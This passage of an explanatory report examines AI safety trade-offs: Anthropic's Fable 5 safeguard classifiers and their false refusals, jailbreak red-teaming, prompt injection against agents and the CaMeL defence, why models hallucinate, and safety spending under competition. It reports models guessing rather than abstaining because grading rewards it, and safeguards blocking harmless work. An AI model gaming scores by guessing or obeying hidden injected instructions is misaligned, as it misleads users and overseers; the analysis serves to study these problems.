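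Most of the gain went to people with everyday questions about health, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no figure for missed attacks. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

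The same doubt applies to computer security. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, reports about 60% fewer safeguard interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. That may well be a good decision, but it changes what the safeguard forbids without making the safeguard more accurate.

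The biology revision is still reasonable evidence that much of the loss of helpfulness at launch was temporary, because it took less than two months and used a method Anthropic already had. However, the emergency security classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July made the model less helpful by flagging more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that its safeguards still send many security and biology requests to less capable models, and it directs affected professionals to verification programmes. These programmes also reduce the loss of helpfulness, by checking who is asking when the intention isn't clear from the request alone.

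### Limiting what an agent can do

A classifier can misjudge whether a text is dangerous. For some attacks, a developer can design the system so that such a mistake does less harm. This is most useful for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email and web browsers. Attackers can target agents with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads.

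CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, takes this approach. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before any action. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction hidden in it can't add a new step that sends the user's files to a stranger.

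This protection also has drawbacks. A plan written in advance works badly for tasks where the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and if these require users to approve too many actions, users will soon get annoyed and approve everything.

CaMeL also doesn't stop a hidden instruction from making a summary false, even if the instruction can't trigger an action. And it is designed for trusted users, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks in which the user is the attacker.

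### Delay as a price

Anthropic could have avoided many of Fable 5's false positives, in which safeguards block harmless requests, by releasing the model later. It estimates that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". In its launch announcement, the company says it prioritized an early, safe release over narrower safeguards.

Delay is expensive for a company with competitors. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $50 million a month until a rival caught up six months later. Two more months of testing would cost $100 million, a third of the advantage, if the rival kept to its schedule. If every company had to do the same tests, the rival would be delayed too, and the developer would keep more of its lead. A common rule can therefore make delay less expensive for each company without any new research, though users would still wait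 longer for the benefits.

Shorter tests save money but can miss serious faults. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. A five-day test would have made the system look stronger than it was. For Fable 5, an outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

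Adding testers can shorten this work only up to a point. The one jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, and a hundred people starting from scratch would be unlikely to find it in one hour each. Once testers find a weakness, the developer has to retrain the classifier and then test it again, which adds time because these steps must happen in order.

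Companies can still start earlier. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's security safeguards, but only in the month before launch, and the less restrictive version arrived almost three months after launch. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because companies learn from real traffic which harmless requests a classifier gets wrong. But if the larger team had started a few months sooner, Anthropic might have been able to launch on the same day with a smaller safety margin.

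## Hallucination: why models guess and what it takes to stop them

Safeguard classifiers are of little use against hallucination, because an invented birthday looks just like a real one. The main remedy is abstention, but a model that abstains withholds some correct answers along with the false ones. How well abstention works therefore depends largely on how well the model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

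### Why pretraining produces errors

The fullest account of the problem is *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang published in September 2025. It compares two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to sort statements into valid and false, when half of them come from the training text and half are random errors. The paper proves that generating is harder, roughly in the sense that

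generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate.

The proof turns a language model into a classifier. Suppose there are |*V*| valid statements and |*E*| plausible false ones. A pretrained model gives each of them a probability, so one can accept a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*| and reject it otherwise. This classifier can go wrong in two ways:

1. It accepts a false statement. The model gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes generate it.
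2. It rejects a valid statement. The model puts too little probability on text that does occur in the training data. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the missing share has gone elsewhere. If it has gone to other rejected statements, nearly all of it is on false ones, because these far outnumber the valid ones.

Either way, the classifier's mistake reappears as false output. The full inequality subtracts two corrections:

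generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The first correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second, *δ*, is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts. Pretraining keeps *δ* small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of the text the classifier accepts up or down would improve the model's predictions.

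If a birthday never appears in the training text, no classifier can achieve a misclassification rate below 50% when telling the right date from a random wrong one, so the formula gives a generative error rate close to 100%. This holds for any model architecture, even if the training text contains no errors.

Other mistakes do follow a pattern that a better model can learn. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it wrongly answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, reliably gets such questions right by spelling out the word. General progress can fix errors of this kind, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

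### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing helps estimate how many such birthdays there are. If 20% of the entries in a long list of birthdays are for people who appear only once, about 20% of any further entries will probably be for people who haven't appeared yet. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that one appears many times.

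The exact guarantee is weaker when there is little data. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of examples, and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If *s* is 20% and *δ* is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%. The paper also describes a method whose error rate is close to *s*, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be. More training text lowers *s* only if it repeats known facts faster than it adds new ones.

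Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that version defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from false ones and counts "I don't know" as valid.

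These results apply to pretrained models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The bound allows this because the program would have a large *δ*, since its output would not resemble the training text. Fine-tuning can move a model toward this behavior, so the theorem explains how hallucination originates but not why it persists after later training.

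### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

The paper attributes this to right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a stated threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

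*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *q*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *q*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling −*qt* leaves *q* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer would score 0.6 points on average and abstaining would score 0, so the model should guess.

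Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. The paper adds two proposals, to change the established benchmarks and to state the penalty in the question. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless.

### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using figures from the GPT-5 system card. The last two columns show the results of applying the scoring rule to those figures, in points per 100 questions.

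| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

The older model would rank higher on a leaderboard that showed only accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many false answers as the newer model, which was only two percentage points less accurate. Because these are different models, abstention may not be the only cause of the drop in false answers. But if abstaining lowers accuracy by only about this much, a developer that leaves its model guessing on half of such questions isn't using an available fix.

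Longer reasoning doesn't automatically produce this restraint. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its first reasoning models declined to answer more often than its other models, and suggested they might be using the extra reasoning to detect gaps in their knowledge. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever abstained.

The table also shows that the better model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Under either penalty, it would have scored higher by never answering.

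Models can still guess too often when they are told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four had negative scores when it was 3 or 9 points. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the instructions were to answer only if it was at least 75% sure.

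The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With ordinary questions, this made all four models less accurate as well as less often wrong, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have had a reason to reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

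So better scoring would remove a reason to reject a method that already works. But stating the scoring rule in the question wouldn't by itself make models good at judging their own confidence. Developers would have to train them to do that, and this experiment didn't test how well that training would work.

### Error rates in 2026

The best independent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

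The test has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The index is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it is the scoring rule with *t* = 0.5. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. A rate of 80% means that the model gave wrong answers to four in five of those questions and abstained or was partly right on the rest, not that four in five of all its answers were false.

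The table combines the launch results of Jackson and colleagues with Artificial Analysis's scores from April 2026 and from around September. Where a source gives only some of the measures, the others are calculated from those, so they may be off by a point or more.

| Model and setting | Date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov. 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
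| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov. 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov. 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr. 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept. 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

When the index launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. By September 2026, less than a year later, the highest score had risen rapidly to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

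But most of the gain seems to have come from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 got 31 percentage points more of the questions right than Claude 4.1 Opus, but only about 7 points fewer wrong. On questions it didn't get right, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. If it had guessed as rarely on those questions as Claude 4.1 Opus, it would have been wrong on about 16% of all questions instead of 24%, and at Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate, about 9%. These estimates are optimistic, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong may be the ones where its mistakes are hardest to notice, and a more cautious model would also withhold some right answers.

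A low hallucination rate isn't enough on its own. The lowest rate in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The index has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would score zero, which would have put it fourth at launch.

The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and removed those that were too easy for leading models. The error rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are higher than people would see in everyday use, especially since most chatbots can now search the web.

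### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

None of these models comes close to zero errors, and some researchers argue that none ever could. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a version of this with diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets:

1. List all language models at every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
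2. List all possible questions, as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to each question *s*ᵢ as something other than what the model *h*ᵢ replies.

Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to *s*ᵢ must instead differ from the replies of all the models up to *h*ᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from a language model used as a general problem solver.

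The proof is valid, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. It defines its "correct answers" to contradict the models, but real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what a model replies. And since people will only ever ask a finite number of questions, a model could fail on infinitely many without anyone noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of objection and, in its subtitle, rejects the innate limit as an explanation for the problems people have in practice.

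Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples, based on how long a computation must take. Listing every 50-letter string from a two-letter alphabet means writing out more than a quadrillion strings. No existing model can do that, but a model could easily decline the request.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same reply in general terms, arguing that hallucination isn't inevitable because a model can abstain. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that as long as it answers some questions outside its training data, one can construct a set of correct answers that makes it wrong. They also say their main theorem doesn't apply to models that get extra information from sources such as databases.

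The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how much a useful model has to answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues for inevitability on different grounds, assuming a world that no training data can fully cover. That is a more realistic worry than an adversarial list of answers, but a model in such a world could still abstain if it recognized that a question was unfamiliar. These proofs don't settle the practical question of whether it can do so reliably.

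### What abstention leaves unsolved

Abstention works best on short questions where the model has some sign that it is guessing. It doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model may give the same false answer twice, and a consistency check won't catch the error.

Long answers are harder too. Suppose a biography makes 30 separate claims, and the model is 98% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is correct is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. For a 95% chance, the model would need to be right about each claim 99.8% of the time. Leaving out the doubtful details or marking them as uncertain is better than refusing to write the biography, since nearly all of it is true. To do this, the model has to judge its confidence in each claim separately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges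 that its categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are too crude for this, because they treat a biography with one wrong date like one that is wrong throughout.

Training a model to abstain is also harder when answers take a lot of work to check, because a developer can't reward a model for abstaining at the right time without knowing whether its answer would have been right. SimpleQA comes with an answer key, but experts may take hours to find a mistake in a legal opinion or a summary of conflicting medical studies.

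With web search, a model has to recall fewer answers from memory, and several studies have found that search reduces hallucination. But when a search finds nothing reliable, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help when a model miscounts letters or misunderstands the question.

Of these problems, unnecessary guessing on short questions looks most like underinvestment. Methods for reducing it exist, and OpenAI's comparison suggests they can have few drawbacks. Missing knowledge accounts for more of the errors in long answers and in subjects that are expensive to check.

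### What customers and leaderboards reward

Developers could win customers by fixing hallucination, which is evidence against neglect as the sole reason it persists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an enormous market for a chatbot that doesn't make things up, and calls it surprising that the industry had only moderately reduced hallucination in three years.

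However, the market rewards honesty about uncertainty less directly than that argument assumes. A user notices a refusal immediately but may discover a false answer much later or not at all. Someone comparing two chatbots for an afternoon could easily prefer the one that always answers. A law firm that has to check every citation would probably prefer the one that sometimes declines, so the pressure on a developer depends on who its customers are.

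Leaderboards have a similar effect. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but ranked only third on the benchmark's index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. A company could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second.

OpenAI's record is informative because its own researchers had diagnosed the problem. When GPT-5 didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining. For GPT-5.5, which came out more than seven months after the paper, this hallucination rate was about 86%. By about September, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 43 and an accuracy of no more than 65% at the same "xhigh" setting as GPT-5.5, which implies a hallucination rate of about two-thirds at most. The scores don't show whether OpenAI had trained Astra to abstain or whether the change came with other improvements. But a drop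 of this size within five months suggests that the earlier rate was not close to a fixed limit.

Part of the apparent difficulty is therefore a choice about what to reward. The commercial argument is more convincing for the errors that remain after a model has learned to abstain, because reducing those errors would win a developer customers without lowering its leaderboard scores.

### The forecasts of 2023

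In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, publicly predicted that developers would largely eliminate hallucination by 2025. The same month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said publicly that he expected it to be much less of a problem within a year and a half to two years, and thought people would no longer be talking about it by then.

Suleyman's forecast was wrong, even if "by 2025" means the end of that year. In September 2025 OpenAI still called hallucination a fundamental challenge for all large language models, and two months later 33 of the 36 models on AA-Omniscience failed to score above zero. The problem doesn't seem limited to unusually hard questions, because gpt-5-thinking-mini, released in August 2025, got 26% of SimpleQA's short, factual questions wrong even though it abstained on more than half.

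Altman's prediction is harder to score because "much better" has no exact meaning. His two years ended in June 2025, when o4-mini was one of OpenAI's current models and got three-quarters of SimpleQA wrong. GPT-5, released two months later, made far fewer errors, so he was roughly right about the direction and a little early. He was wrong that people would stop talking about hallucinations, since three months after his deadline OpenAI published a paper on why they persist.

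## How much developers spend on safety, and why not more

The leading developers don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders can't tell how much work went into reducing hallucination after those forecasts. They have to estimate safety spending from research papers, staff profiles and occasional company disclosures. By every such measure, safety gets a small share of the total, but how small depends heavily on what one counts.

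### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University made the broadest count of AI safety research, using a model it trained to find safety-related articles in a large collection of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but the rest of the field grew too.

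ETO's newer data, which run to 2024, imply that safety made up nearly 3% of AI research articles, based on rounded figures. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles overall. The rise in safety's share from 2% may not be real, because ETO also improved its data between the two editions.

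A count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences gives a higher share for safety. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% at the first two conferences of 2026.

The counts disagree partly because, as ETO points out, researchers have no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field. ETO tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety. The conference count was stricter and put work on truthfulness in a separate category, so most research on hallucination probably didn't count as safety. About a third of its safety papers were on adversarial robustness, safeguards or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concentrates on AI systems after their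 release, while an earlier survey it cites covered only technical work before release.

Papers are also a poor guide to what companies do. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which both publish much of their research on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked at 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and found that the share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a language model classified these by title alone, and the analysis counted a short post the same as a year's research. Its author also suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more.

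### Counting people and computing

Staff numbers come closer to measuring effort. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people with vague job titles, but it probably missed others whose work isn't described online.

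OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none of them would provide a better figure. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 people at the company was a serious undercount. (In November 2026 it announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, so the figure is now out of date in any case.)

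Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because much safety work is also product work. An engineer who trains a chatbot to admit uncertainty makes it both safer and more useful, and may have a product job title. The team that spent several weeks rewriting Fable 5's biology safeguards may never publish a paper about it. However, a company can describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, and outsiders can't tell the difference without seeing how employees spend their time.

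Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it dedicated between 6% and 12% of its computing to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. That is a substantial share, but monitoring is mostly part of running the agents. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents it runs, it would need about twice as much computing to monitor them, and it wouldn't necessarily learn anything new about how to make them safe.

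Money is the hardest to estimate. If each of the 373 safety staff at the four companies cost $2 million a year in pay and computing, an illustrative figure, the total would be about $750 million. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic, one of the four, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The safety total would be less than 1% of that, although the proceeds of a share sale aren't a yearly budget.

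In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and colleagues called on companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety. Glass.ai's 3.4% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of all employees, including lawyers and sales staff. If only half the employees did research, the safety share would be nearly 7% and would still have to rise about fivefold to reach a third. Including safety work done on products could close some of that gap, but that work would have to involve more than a thousand people Glass.ai didn't count.

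The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of independent experts evaluate companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel also considers what companies choose to disclose in response to the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which invites each company to showcase its practices and policies for managing risk. Such an evaluation can reveal that a company lacks a policy, but it can't replace an audited budget.

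### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made a public commitment that outsiders could have checked. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to Superalignment, a new team formed to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount.

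The team got a much smaller amount through the quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had been the only member with enough influence to argue for more. He stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

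Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was also less generous than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The 20% also applied only to computing secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total computing later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

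This is good evidence of underinvestment, because researchers asked for the means to test their ideas and didn't get them. It is unknown whether those ideas would have worked. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious plans.

### Harm to outsiders and help to rivals

A company has a financial reason to spend too little when other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose each doubling of safety spending halves the expected harm, so that spending *x* leaves harm of *K*/*x*, where *K* is a constant. If the developer bears only a fraction *λ* of the harm, its total cost is

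*x* + *λK*/*x*,

which is lowest when *x* = √(*λK*). If it had to bear all the harm, it would spend √*K*. A developer that bears 1% of the harm will therefore spend a tenth of what it would spend if it bore all of it, and the expected harm will be ten times as high. It can do this without being careless or mistaken about the risk.

Safety research can also help competitors. Anthropic paid for the work behind its classifiers and then published the design, so a rival could copy the method and skip most of the failed experiments. That reduces the commercial advantage of doing the research first. It probably isn't a major deterrent to research on preventing jailbreaks, though, because a rival still has to adapt the method to its own model. Some have been slow to do so, judging by the large gap in safeguards between developers.

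Delay may be the strongest deterrent to spending more on safety. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial because often only a few months separate the leading American companies. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also just gone public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the pressure to satisfy investors as well as keep to its safety values.

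### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Their model has four main assumptions:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down.
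3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

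Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI would now be riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

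The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

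In these examples, more teams and greater enmity between them both raise the risk. However, extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close.

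When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its AI has only a 20% chance of succeeding. The case where capabilities are known is probably the closest to the present, since developers can compare their released models on public benchmarks.

The model has no regulator that could punish teams for taking risks, and only the first team to finish gets to build an AI, whereas real developers release many models and can profit without coming first. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, objected that teams need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. The model also assumes that any team could make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. So it explains how competition can lead teams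 to neglect a tractable problem, but it can't help determine whether jailbreaks or hallucinations are tractable.

### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model predicts, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

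Amodei defended Anthropic's position in November 2026, in the essay that announced the six-week delay. KTVU reports that he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

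The argument about rivals has some force, because a company that pauses alone loses influence over how others build AI. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and it supports what is most profitable for each of them. Amodei responded by asking for laws that would bind all developers, including mandatory testing and measures to control the pace of development. A law could also allow more safety than the race model's equilibrium if governments enforced it against every serious competitor.

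Competition hasn't removed Anthropic's freedom to choose, however. It accepted the six-week delay although, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted it.

### How much would be worth spending

Even if competition keeps spending low, we still need to know how much would be enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society as a whole should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. That outcome is far worse than most jailbreaks and hallucinations, but the paper's method shows how the right amount of spending depends on how tractable the problem is.

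Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on an average American's life when they decide which safety rules are worthwhile. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over one or two decades, that is roughly 5–10% of income each year, which would be justified if the money removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

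To allow for spending that works less well, he uses the formula

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*).

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *x* is spending, *α* measures its effectiveness, and *φ* is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. This *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The first term is the risk that spending cannot reduce, and the second shrinks as spending rises.

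Jones expresses effectiveness as *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. If the danger is *T* years away, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately

*W* − 1/(*ξT*),

where *W* is the value of the lives that the money could save, measured in years of GDP. In his main example, the danger is ten years away, and an average person's remaining life will then be worth about 120 years' income in today's terms. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, *W* is 120 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6. If *ξ* is also a half, the second term is 0.2, and the best share is 40% of GDP. That is too large for the approximation to be accurate, and the exact solution is 15.8%.

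The table shows how the exact solution changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |

Spending in the last row is lower than in the main example because very effective spending solves most of the problem sooner. Low spending can therefore be right both for a problem that is easy to solve and for one that is nearly impossible.

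The best amount to spend is zero when *ξ* × *T* × *W* is less than 1. In the main example, this product is 3. If spending a year's GDP removed less than about a sixth of the removable risk, it would be better to spend nothing. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations.

Nobody has measured *ξ* or *φ*. Lashkari stresses the "huge uncertainty" about such values in his *Discussion* of the paper. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure. The simulations cover a wide range of assumptions, but the average depends on the ranges Jones chose.

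Low spending is evidence of underinvestment only if the problem is tractable. A company may be right to refuse to spend another billion dollars on adversarial training of image classifiers, since scaling it up has brought such small gains. Refusing to spend that money on safeguard classifiers would be harder to defend, because they have improved quickly when companies worked on them.

### Whether more money would help

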